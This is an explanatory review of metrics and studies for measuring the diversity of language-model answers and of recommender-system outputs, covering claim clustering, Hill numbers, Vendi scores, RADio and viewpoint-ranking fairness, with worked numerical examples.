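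2. Llama 3.1 70B read each answer three sentences at a time and listed the separate claims about the topic.
3. A program compared each new claim with the six most similar earlier ones. A smaller language model checked whether the two claims in each pair entailed each other, which is the test of meaning that semantic entropy uses. A claim that passed joined the group of its best match, and any other claim started a new group.

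A claim has to match only one member of a group to join it, so large groups can drift from their original meaning. The program therefore ran a second clustering method on every group of more than 100 claims to break it up.

Each step introduces errors, and Wright and colleagues had a language model grade samples of the output. The extracted claims scored 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the text, but the extraction missed an average of 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage. Another version of the prompt missed only 0.06 but was slightly less faithful. They chose the more faithful version because they would later discard some of the claims anyway.

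The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, where 4 means that most claims in a group share at least one piece of information. The grader also compared ungrouped claims with groups of similar claims, and found that 13.79% of the ungrouped claims should have been in the group they were compared with. These figures are approximate. Two people who rated the cohesion of the same groups agreed only moderately (correlation 0.44), and the grader's ratings correlated at 0.68 with the labels the human raters settled on.

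Missed matches raise the diversity score because the program counts a restated claim as a new one. Comparisons between models still hold if the program misses matches equally often for all of them. But a model that rephrases the same few points in more varied wording could score higher without making more distinct claims.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The entailment check ran about 744 million times, so a method that takes less compute would be useful. Methods that compare wording take the least compute. Self-BLEU, for example, measures how many short word sequences the sentences in a set share, and less overlap counts as more diversity.

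Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity metrics on small sets of sentences about everyday situations. In one set, all four sentences describe a couple walking their dog in the park every morning or evening, with the words in different orders. In another, one of the couples leaves the dog at home, and one sentence is about how much the dog enjoys the walk. Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher means more diverse, was 0.593 for the near-identical sentences and 0.486 for the more varied ones. A metric that compares meanings scored the more varied set higher.

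Word-based metrics gave high scores even to nonsense, such as sentences with their words shuffled at random. Zhang and colleagues found these metrics reliable when the sentences were well written, while metrics based on meaning also worked on poor sentences. The reference judgments came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of 70 pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order, so they had it score each set instead.

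Metrics based on meaning usually rely on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Most metrics compare these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

Two texts can be very similar without making the same claim. In an example from Wright and colleagues, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" has a similarity of 0.94 to its own negation and 0.805 to "Claude Shannon is the father of quantum theory". When the researchers dropped the entailment check and grouped claims by similarity alone, cohesion fell from 4.17 to 3.48, while the share of claims wrongly left out of a group fell from 13.8% to 0.4%. Grouping by similarity alone merges claims that differ, while the entailment check separates some that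 belong together. On contested topics merging is the worse error, because it can put a position and its denial in the same group.

### Hill-Shannon diversity

The simplest score is richness, the number of groups. It ignores how often each claim occurs. Suppose one model makes 100 claims about democracy that fall into ten groups of ten. Another also makes 100 claims, but 91 repeat one idea and the other nine each express a different one. Richness is 10 for both models, although readers of the second will mostly see a single idea.

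Wright and colleagues use Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists developed for comparing the variety of species. It is the exponential of entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. For ten groups of ten claims, the entropy is ln 10 and D is 10. For the lopsided model, the entropy is −(0.91 ln 0.91 + 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.50, and D is about 1.65. The lopsided model's output is therefore about as varied as 1.65 equally common claims.

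The measure belongs to a family called Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q sets how much weight common claims get. With q = 0, the formula gives richness. As q approaches 1, it gives Hill-Shannon diversity. With q = 2, rare claims hardly affect the score, and the lopsided model scores 1.21.

Hill numbers are easier to compare than entropies. A model that makes twenty claims equally often has a Hill-Shannon diversity of 20, twice that of a model with ten. Its entropy is only 30% higher, at 3.00 nats instead of 2.30.

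### Sample coverage

A fair comparison also has to allow for claims missing from the sample. A few hundred claims may include nearly every distinct claim a repetitive model makes, while a varied model keeps producing new ones. If both samples are the same size, the varied model's score falls further short of its true value, and the gap between the two models looks smaller than it is.

Sample coverage, the estimated share of a model's full output distribution that the sample has already seen, makes it possible to correct for this. It uses the number of claims that have turned up only once or twice:

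sample coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups with a single claim, and f₂ is the number with two. The lopsided model has nine groups with a single claim and none with two, so its sample coverage is 0.91, which means about 91% of its further claims should belong to groups already in the sample. For the ten equal groups, f₁ is zero and sample coverage is 1.

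Wright and colleagues calculated sample coverage for every model on a topic, then randomly removed claims from the better-covered samples until all of them matched the lowest value. In the example, roughly 20 of the 100 evenly spread claims would be enough to reach a sample coverage of 0.91. Their Hill-Shannon diversity would average about 8, lower than 10 but still far above 1.65.

The correction depends heavily on f₁, which includes every claim that the program wrongly left ungrouped. The grouping error therefore affects both the score and the estimate of sample coverage.

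### Results for 27 models

The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families and dated from late 2022 to August 2025. Thirty of the topics were general, such as universal basic income and free speech. The researchers chose another 125 by hand, most of them about people and events in 12 countries. The 1.7 million answers contained 70 million claims.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next for most model sizes in every family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 2,621, more than five times that of GPT-4o. The rise is evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming narrower. But GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so we don't know whether the trend holds for the models of 2026.

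For comparison, the researchers ran up to 40 top Google results for each topic through the same pipeline. The pages scored 3,110, 18.7% more than GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger. The pages had much lower sample coverage than the models' answers, so more pages would have added many more new claims.

The comparison describes what a population of readers could learn. Few people would send a model 200 requests about the Berlin Wall or read 40 web pages about it. Someone who reads one answer might learn roughly as much as someone who reads one page. The difference appears across many readers, because the web pages have different authors while the answers all come from one model.

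Models made more varied claims with retrieval-augmented generation, which gives them passages found by search before they answer. After statistical adjustment for differences between the models, answers from memory scored an average of 940, and retrieval added 657. This benefit could shrink if machine-written text fills the web.

Larger models were less diverse. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters scored 219 points higher, and those with 27 billion or more scored 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so give more uniform answers about a topic. Small models may also get part of their lead from mistakes, because the pipeline does not check whether claims are true and counts an invented date as much as a real one.

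When models answered from memory, topics about most countries had similar scores, with somewhat higher ones for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Retrieval helped most for general topics and for those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 12 countries and the general topics. The researchers searched from the US region, which may explain why some countries' topics had less varied sources.

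A count by country does not show whose account of events the claims follow. The researchers studied this separately by comparing the claims with Wikipedia. The results are also limited to topics with a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia, which excludes obscure subjects, about which models may make the fewest claims.

### The Vendi score

Grouping claims requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2023, uses degrees of similarity instead. To compute it for n claims, a researcher fills an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues, which summarise how the similarities are arranged. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. The score is 1 if all the claims are identical and n if they have nothing in common. If every similarity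 is either 0 or 1, the score equals the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups.

When the Vendi score is computed from embeddings, it can count two contradictory claims as hardly more than one, because embeddings can rate a claim and its denial as very similar. For example, a similarity of 0.94 between the claim that Shannon is the father of information theory and its denial gives eigenvalues of 0.97 and 0.03, and a Vendi score of 1.14.

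*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) used the Vendi score and related metrics to test which setups make models produce more varied opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real conversations. Another model extracted the opinions from each answer, leaving out facts and practical advice. Human annotators accepted 98.2% of a sample of 398 extracted opinions.

The set-ups varied in persona and response format. The model had either no persona or one of four kinds, ranging from a single sentence about an occupation to a 150-word biography. It gave a single answer, answered follow-up questions as in an interview, or took part in a discussion among five personas.

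Yao separates diversity within a condition from diversity between conditions. The first is the spread of opinions that one set-up produces. The second shows whether two set-ups produce different opinions:

between-condition diversity = VS(A ∪ B) − w_A VS(A) − w_B VS(B)

VS is the Vendi score, A ∪ B is the pooled set of opinions, and the weights are each set-up's share of that pool. Suppose two equally large sets each score 10. If the pooled set also scores 10, the second set adds nothing and the result is zero. If the pooled set scores 20, the two sets have nothing in common and the result is 10.

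A one-sentence description of an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in diversity within a condition. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced diversity for three of the seven models. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, had a negligible effect, and so did an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

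Interviews and group discussions both produced more varied opinions than single answers did. On average, 79% of the opinion groups found in one had no close match in the other. About 30% have no close match even between two random halves of the same set-up, so roughly 50 percentage points reflect a real difference between interviews and discussions. A researcher who measured diversity only within each set-up would have missed this difference.

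Other embedding models ranked the set-ups in much the same order. But if they also place an opinion close to its denial, all of these scores may underestimate disagreement. The metrics also don't measure whether anyone holds the opinions, so an implausible opinion can raise the score.

### Similarity of whole answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* presents its rising scores as a correction to more pessimistic work, especially *Artificial Hivemind*. For that study, researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations, more than half of which asked for creative writing. They chose 100 queries and had more than 70 models each answer every query 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8.

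Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. For each query, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, and the 50 answers most alike came from about eight models on average.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers give a figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to different queries, and they describe it as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a closer comparison: pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20% to 32%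 of them were above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some convergence remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues put almost the same request to 15 mostly newer models and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) came next, both more common than a weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer images. The exponential of the entropy was 6.23.

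However, much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, 85.1% used the river, and the score was only 1.86. The answers are concentrated on one idea, although the description of two clusters was wrong. The pattern persists in newer models. Across 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805 for a set that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

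Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, which is computed from embeddings and, like the Vendi score, is the exponential of an entropy over eigenvalues, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a model labelled the core idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The share of answers without a clear label roughly doubled, so the idea count is uncertain too. At least part of the increase in effective rank may reflect more varied language instead of new ideas, which is a reason for caution about metrics based on embeddings.

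### Lists of valid answers

Another approach compares a model's answers with those it could have given. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) defines epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to write about a well-known member of each of six professions. The requests came in six formats, such as a poem or a short article, and each model answered each request 100 times. The researchers then compared the names in the answers with Wikipedia's lists for those professions.

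| Profession | People on the list | Named by any model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

The percentages depend heavily on the length of the lists. The models named more composers than women philosophers, but the list of composers is 16 times as long. Many of the 4,983 composers are probably not well known, so leaving them out is hardly a failure.

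The concentration on a few people is more striking. When asked for a short article about a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. Raising the temperature did little to reduce this concentration. In one example, it changed the style of Gemini 3 Flash's text about a chemist, but the chemist was still Antoine Lavoisier.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which users get from ordinary prompts, from latent diversity, which a researcher can draw out with effort. To measure latent diversity, they repeated each request up to 100 times, listing names for the model to avoid. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average of 1.9 different valid names in ten ordinary answers, but about 88 in 100 rounds of this procedure.

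Users can get more variety without the full procedure. Across all models, ten ordinary answers contained an average of 2.9 different valid names, compared with 8.2 when the user kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?" in a single conversation.

The same study also included requests for proofs of nine mathematical results, each repeated ten times. Models repeatedly used Euclid's argument to prove that there are infinitely many primes, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs. For Fermat's little theorem, the Gemini models tended to use one method and the GPT models another, so students may learn different approaches depending on which model they use.

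Someone who asks a model for an example of a physicist loses little if it names Einstein. But if thirty pupils in a class each ask and all write their essays about Einstein, the class learns about only one physicist.

### Counting only usable outputs

A metric that counted every distinct name would give a model a higher score for invalid answers. With the longer procedure, 71% of the names from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, one of the smallest models in this test, were invalid. For example, it named Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

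In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) count only outputs of sufficient quality. They mainly wanted to know whether preference tuning, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, makes its output less diverse, as many earlier studies had found.

They began with programming, because a computer can check programs without anyone's opinion. Each of 108 tasks described what kind of input a program would receive but left open what it should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all the tests. The basic score is:

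effective semantic diversity = number of different valid meanings ÷ number of outputs

Suppose an untuned model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run, and all 20 do different things. Its score is 0.20. After tuning, 80 of 100 programs run, and they do 40 different things, so the score is 0.40. The working programs have become more repetitive, but the user gets twice as many distinct working programs.

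Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Preference-tuned models often looked less diverse when the researchers ignored quality. The valid programs these models wrote were also less varied, but tuning increased the number of valid programs enough to raise effective semantic diversity.

A second version of the score, which compares outputs in pairs, can still be higher when some programs are invalid. It counts a pair as different if exactly one of the two programs is valid. Five identical valid programs and five invalid ones would score 0.56, while ten identical valid programs would score zero.

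The results were similar for stories, but GPT-4.1-mini judged both their quality and their similarity. *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 people rated each of 750 answers, gives some reason for caution about such judges. Ratings from language models matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. A judge that favors one style could rate a good but unusual story as poor.

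The favourable verdict on preference tuning may not apply to opinions. It depends on untuned models producing many unusable outputs, which tuning makes usable. In a survey question with fixed options, every option is a valid answer, so tuning that moves all the answers to one side reduces variety without making more outputs usable.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four main studies count different things and compare them with different standards.

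| Study | What it counts | Prompts | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Groups of equivalent claims | 200 different requests per topic | Earlier models and web pages |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | Similarity of whole answers | The same query 50 times | Randomly paired answers |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Names and methods of proof | The same request, repeated | Wikipedia lists and known proofs |
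| Shypula and colleagues | Different outputs that are good enough | The same task, repeated | Models without preference tuning |

The choice of unit alone can change the result. When Wright and colleagues applied the similarity metric from *Artificial Hivemind* to their own set of answers, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, as did most of the improvement over time. GPT-5 still stood out, and web pages were still more varied than any model's output. Two essays about the Berlin Wall have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if one contains dozens of details that the other lacks.

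The claim count also depends on the prompts, because a request for a blog post and a request for a list of objections bring out different claims. Using 200 different requests therefore raises the total, while repeating one request shows only how much the model varies by itself. A model can also write about Lavoisier every time it is asked to choose a chemist and still make many distinct claims. This is how GPT-5 could lead the claim count while GPT-5.2, a later version, named just 2.2 different people in ten answers.

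A model can also give more diverse answers than its predecessors and still leave out most of a long list. For many users, a comparison with people who answer the same prompts would be more relevant, but none of the four studies includes one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use them as a baseline.

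## Diversity metrics from recommender systems

Recommender systems choose films, products and news articles for their users, and researchers were measuring the diversity of those choices long before people asked chatbots for suggestions. Developers first judged these systems by how accurately they predicted what a user would click or rate highly. This caused a problem that *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) describes as overfitting. A system can fit someone's past choices so closely that it misses their other interests, and a person who has watched three French comedies then gets only French comedies. Researchers therefore added "beyond-accuracy" metrics, such as novelty, coverage and diversity.

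### Lists, catalogues and popular items

Intra-list diversity is the average distance between the items in one list:

ILD = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j)

Here n is the number of items, d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose a list has four films, and the distance is 1 if two films come from different countries and 0 if they come from the same one. If three films are French and one is Korean, three of the six pairs have a distance of 1, so the score is 0.5. If two are French and two are Korean, four pairs have a distance of 1, and the score is 0.67. If all four films come from different countries, the score is 1.

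The diversity score depends on how the distance between items is measured. Four comedy films from four countries would score 0 if distance were measured by genre. Researchers could measure distance by viewpoint instead, but Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) note in *RADio* that researchers mostly compare word counts or embeddings.

Intra-list diversity also ignores what other users see. If a system shows everyone the same four films from four countries, every list gets a perfect score. Catalogue coverage looks across users:

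catalogue coverage = items recommended to at least one user ÷ all items in the catalogue

A film shown to one person counts as much here as a film shown to everyone. To measure concentration on popular items, researchers often use the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of times the system recommended item i, n is the size of the catalogue and x̄ is the average number of recommendations per item. G is 0 if all items appear equally often and approaches 1 if a single item in a large catalogue gets all the recommendations. Suppose a catalogue has four films, and a system recommends one of them 97 times and the others once each. Catalogue coverage is 100%, but the Gini index is 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four items.

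### Different topics, same viewpoint

A list of news articles can cover many topics and still present only one viewpoint. Mulder and colleagues distinguish topic diversity, such as one article on the coronavirus and another on a farmers' strike, from differences of opinion on coronavirus measures. If four articles on four topics all defend the government, their intra-list diversity is 1 when distance is based on topic and 0 when it is based on viewpoint. Four articles about lockdowns with four different viewpoints get the reverse scores. Counting publishers doesn't measure viewpoint diversity either, because several newspapers can take the same position.

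Mulder and colleagues tried to measure viewpoints through framing, the way an article selects some aspects of an issue and leaves out others. Their program looks for four parts of a frame: what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or praise, and what should be done. It relies on the fact that opinion pieces usually introduce the problem at the start and recommend a remedy at the end, a structure that interviews, for example, don't share. The program reordered lists of Dutch opinion pieces to increase the distance between frames. In a test with more than 2,000 readers, people read these lists about as much as lists chosen only for relevance.

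### RADio

How much diversity a news site needs depends on what the diversity is for. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive metrics, which measure variety in general, from normative ones, which measure whether recommendations serve a democratic purpose. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five normative measures for news. RADio puts all five on the same scale by comparing, for each measure, the distribution for the recommended articles with the distribution for a reference, such as the available articles.

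RADio's score is the Jensen-Shannon distance, computed with base-2 logarithms so it ranges from 0 to 1. Because readers pay less attention to articles further down a list, RADio gives the article at rank r a weight of 1/r. Suppose half of the available articles support a policy and half oppose it, and a list shows two supporting articles followed by two opposing ones. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, so the supporting articles get 72% of the weight. The distance from the even split is 0.19, whereas it would be 0 without the weights.

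Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on Microsoft's MIND dataset, which records what a million users of MSN News saw and clicked in late 2019. The table compares LSTUR, a neural recommender trained to predict clicks, with a random ordering of the same candidate articles.

| Measure | What it compares | LSTUR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics in the list and in the user's reading history | 0.58 | 0.66 |
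| Fragmentation | News events in two users' lists | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the list and in the available articles | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Representation | Political actors in the list and in the available articles | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | Shares of minority and majority voices in the list and in the available articles | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Calibration also has a version for how difficult the articles are to read.

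A higher score means a larger difference, which isn't necessarily better. A news organisation would accept high fragmentation if it wants to serve each reader's personal interests, but would aim for a low score if it wants citizens to debate the same events. For representation, it might want to reflect the available articles, give all sides equal space, or favour neglected ones. *D-RDW* (2025), a study of a news recommendation algorithm, applies the same idea to older metrics by evaluating intra-list diversity and the Gini index against a chosen mix of articles rather than their theoretical best values of 1 and 0.

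The random ordering shows a problem with short lists. It scored highest on representation, even though random choices should reflect the available articles over many lists. RADio averages the distances of individual lists, so chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. This explains why the score is above zero, but not why it is twice LSTUR's.

The labels are also crude. The test of representation counted mentions of politicians and parties, but an article can mention a party to attack it. The test of alternative voices counted a person as a minority voice if the program could not match their name to a Wikipedia page. Because the Jensen-Shannon distance treats categories as unrelated, replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party.

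### Viewpoints in search rankings

Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapted measures that others had designed to check, for example, whether women appear lower than men in a list of job candidates. Their example is a search for "Should zoos exist?", with each result labelled on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting. An evaluator picks a viewpoint to protect, such as opposition to zoos, and checks whether its share near the top of the ranking matches its share in the whole ranking:

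nDD = (1/Z) × Σ |pᵢ − p| / log₂(i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the protected viewpoint's share of the top i results, p is its share of all results, and the sum runs over every rank. Dividing by the logarithm gives the top ranks more weight. Z is the sum for the most biased ordering possible, so that ordering scores 1.

To test the metric, Draws and colleagues simulated rankings of 700 results with different amounts of bias. With no bias, nDD averaged about 0.08. When the bias pushed the protected viewpoint down as strongly as possible, nDD was between 0.55 and 0.85. Scores were lower when fewer results held that viewpoint, so the metric is least sensitive to bias against small minorities. A version that protects all seven viewpoints at once, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, stayed between 0.07 and 0.21 even under the strongest bias, so its scores are not comparable with nDD scores.

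These metrics work poorly on short lists. If two results support zoos and two oppose them, the first result has to be on one side or the other, and even the fairest order gets an nDD of 0.65. The metrics also measure only the order of the results. If 95 of 100 results support zoos and the five opposing ones are spread evenly through the ranking, the score is low although the results as a whole are one-sided.

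### Why viewpoint labels are scarce

Both RADio and the ranking metrics require a viewpoint label for each article, but none of the four main public news datasets includes such labels. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender, and 57% of them used MIND, one of these datasets. MIND puts all its political news in a single category, and only about 30% of its articles are news.

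Researchers could add labels themselves, but only one of the four datasets, from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, includes the full text. MIND and another dataset link to the articles instead, and by May 2025 those links no longer worked. Programs that detect viewpoints are not ready for off-the-shelf use, and non-experts tend to label inconsistently. A single well-labelled dataset would not be enough either, because the relevant viewpoints change over time and differ between countries, so labels for American party politics are of little use for a Dutch debate about farming.

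### Historical figures, television series and cities

For recommended people, books or places, labels such as nationality or century are easier to obtain than viewpoints, so most audits of language models have measured those labels instead. *Growing a Tail* (Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem et al., 2024) asked eight models for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. Each model was asked each question ten times, giving up to 30 answers per question. The human comparison was the first ten replies to the same questions on the social network X. Human answers had an entropy of 4.6 to 4.7 bits, compared with averages of 2.1 to 2.9 for the models.

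The table shows the results for historical figures. It covers the six models whose temperature, the setting for randomness, the researchers could change.

| Set-up | Answers | Different people named | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on X | 28 | 25 | 4.6 |
| Average model, temperature 0.3 | 30 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Temperature 1 | 29 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| "Answer from diverse perspectives" added after the question | 30 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
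| Both changes | 30 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Six models pooled, temperature 0.3 | 180 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Six models pooled, both changes | 180 | 37 | 4.2 |

Charles Darwin, Karl Marx and Abraham Lincoln kept appearing in most of the models' answers. Intra-list diversity would not detect this repetition across answers, because the three people within each answer are different. Pooling the models helped little at first, since their answers mostly contained the same people, but it helped much more when combined with the other changes.

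Higher entropy did not always mean more cultural variety. The pooled models' entropy for television series reached 5.1 bits, above the human value, but almost all the series were still in English. With both changes, the share of women among the historical figures rose from 17% to 30%.

The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. Ten people on X are not a representative sample, and those who reply in a public thread may avoid names that others have already given. A temperature of 0.3 also makes a model more repetitive than a temperature of 1, so part of the gap comes from the settings. Data collection ran from July 2023 to February 2024, and all the models are now outdated. However, Kirsten and colleagues still found concentrated answers when they asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for well-known scientists.

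### Multilingual prompting

In multilingual prompting, a program asks the same question in several languages, adds a cultural cue to each version and combines the answers. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, tested it on 105 requests such as "Name some writers that inspire you". Each method produced three lists of ten names. GPT-4o-mini labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, and the researchers computed the entropy of each attribute, scaled to a maximum of 1. The table shows the average of the three entropies.

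| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded three times | 0.315 | 0.311 |
| English, with "Please try to be as diverse as possible" | 0.370 | 0.341 |
| English, with earlier answers shown and a request for new ones | 0.378 | 0.359 |
| English, with cues such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant" | 0.360 | 0.377 |
| The same cues, with the questions in English, Chinese and Japanese | 0.415 | 0.402 |

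Adding a name, birthplace and favourite food to the multilingual prompts raised the score for Llama to 0.428 but lowered it for GPT-4o to 0.387. In preliminary tests, changing only the language, without adding a cue, did not increase diversity. It also did not bring models closer to local opinion in the survey comparisons by Durmus and Wedgwood and their colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to agree or disagree with statements about social norms, such as whether it is wrong to keep your health a secret. They chose statements that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with. For GPT-4o, the entropy of agreement rose from 0.076 with English prompts to 0.247 with the fuller multilingual prompts, but the three answers to most statements must still have been on the same side.

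Asking in the relevant language also reduced the number of invented people. Human annotators searched for samples of 105 Chinese names together with the professions in the requests. When the prompt was in Chinese, 87.6% of the names belonged to a real person in that profession, compared with 73.3% when the prompt was in English and contained only the cultural cue.

Part of the improvement follows from the design. If one list is mostly American, one mostly Chinese and one mostly Japanese, the combined list will have a higher entropy of nationalities, even if it includes nobody from Africa or South America. Adding a fourth and fifth language increased diversity further, but someone still has to choose the languages. Users benefit only if the system combines the lists, because a person who asks once in English gets only the English answer.

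### Audits of scholars, towns and restaurants

Recommending scholars is a useful test because publication databases show who works in a field. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models to name five kinds of physicist: experts in a field, influential scientists in a discipline, scientists from a certain period, scientists at a certain career stage, and counterparts to a given scholar. They compared the names with records from the American Physical Society and OpenAlex, an open index of research.

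Barolo and colleagues found that the models mostly named real scientists but became less accurate when a request specified a field, period or career stage. The models favoured senior and highly cited scholars, under-represented Asian scientists and over-represented White ones. They also reproduced the predominance of men in physics. Whether the share of women they named counts as fair depends on the reference, because it may match the share in the profession and still be far from half.

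Later audits try to separate the model's influence from that of the prompt and settings. *Whose Name Comes Up? Benchmarking and Intervention-Based Auditing* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) evaluates models together with changes users can make when querying them. The third *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit compares 43 models across six disciplines and varies the language, location and role in the prompt.

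For places, the right set of answers depends more on who is asking. *Unequal Opportunities* (2025) examines bias in recommendations of US cities and towns, and its supplementary material includes real questions from Reddit. One is from a person moving to New Jersey for a promotion. A list covering the whole country wouldn't help that person, so an evaluator has to restrict the catalogue to towns within commuting distance of the job before measuring coverage.

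*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) audits three models' restaurant recommendations for 304 neighbourhoods in five US cities, using 320 made-up user profiles that varied in income, age, sex and whether the person lived in the area. The models invented restaurants and consistently overlooked real ones, and the inventions were concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. A count of distinct restaurants could therefore make a neighbourhood look well covered when some of those restaurants don't exist.

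### Fairness in film and music recommendations

Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash changes its recommendations when users describe themselves. A neutral prompt said that the user was a fan of a certain director or musician and asked for 25 films or songs. Other versions added one of 31 descriptions, such as a religion, occupation or nationality. For each description, the researchers calculated how similar the new lists were to the neutral ones. They then took the gap between the most and least similar groups:

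fairness gap = highest average similarity − lowest average similarity

One of their similarity measures is the Jaccard index, the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on either list. By this measure, the gaps were:

| Description added | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.260 | 0.348 |
| Continent | 0.151 | 0.136 |
| Occupation | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| Gender | 0.035 | 0.039 |

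If the groups' tastes are the same, a large gap means that the default list suits some groups better than others. A large gap could also reflect a reasonable attempt to personalise. A gap of zero does not show that the recommendations are diverse, because a model that gave everyone the same 25 songs would have no gap.

The paper's own experiments measure only the similarity of lists, although it presents entropy and fairness as parts of one evaluation. For entropy, it relies on earlier studies, including one on film and grocery data in which higher entropy was associated with less accurate rankings. Such datasets record what each user chose, so rankings can be checked against a correct answer, but most requests for a recommendation have no such answer. The fairness experiments also set the temperature to zero, so repeated sampling would produce almost no variation.

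### What chatbots lack

A film service has a complete list of the titles it can recommend and a log of what it showed to each user, but a chatbot has no fixed catalogue. As Barolo told Computer Weekly, language models are not databases, and they sometimes name scientists who don't exist, particularly when asked for long lists. Researchers therefore use Wikipedia or OpenAlex as the catalogue, so anyone missing from that source cannot count towards coverage.

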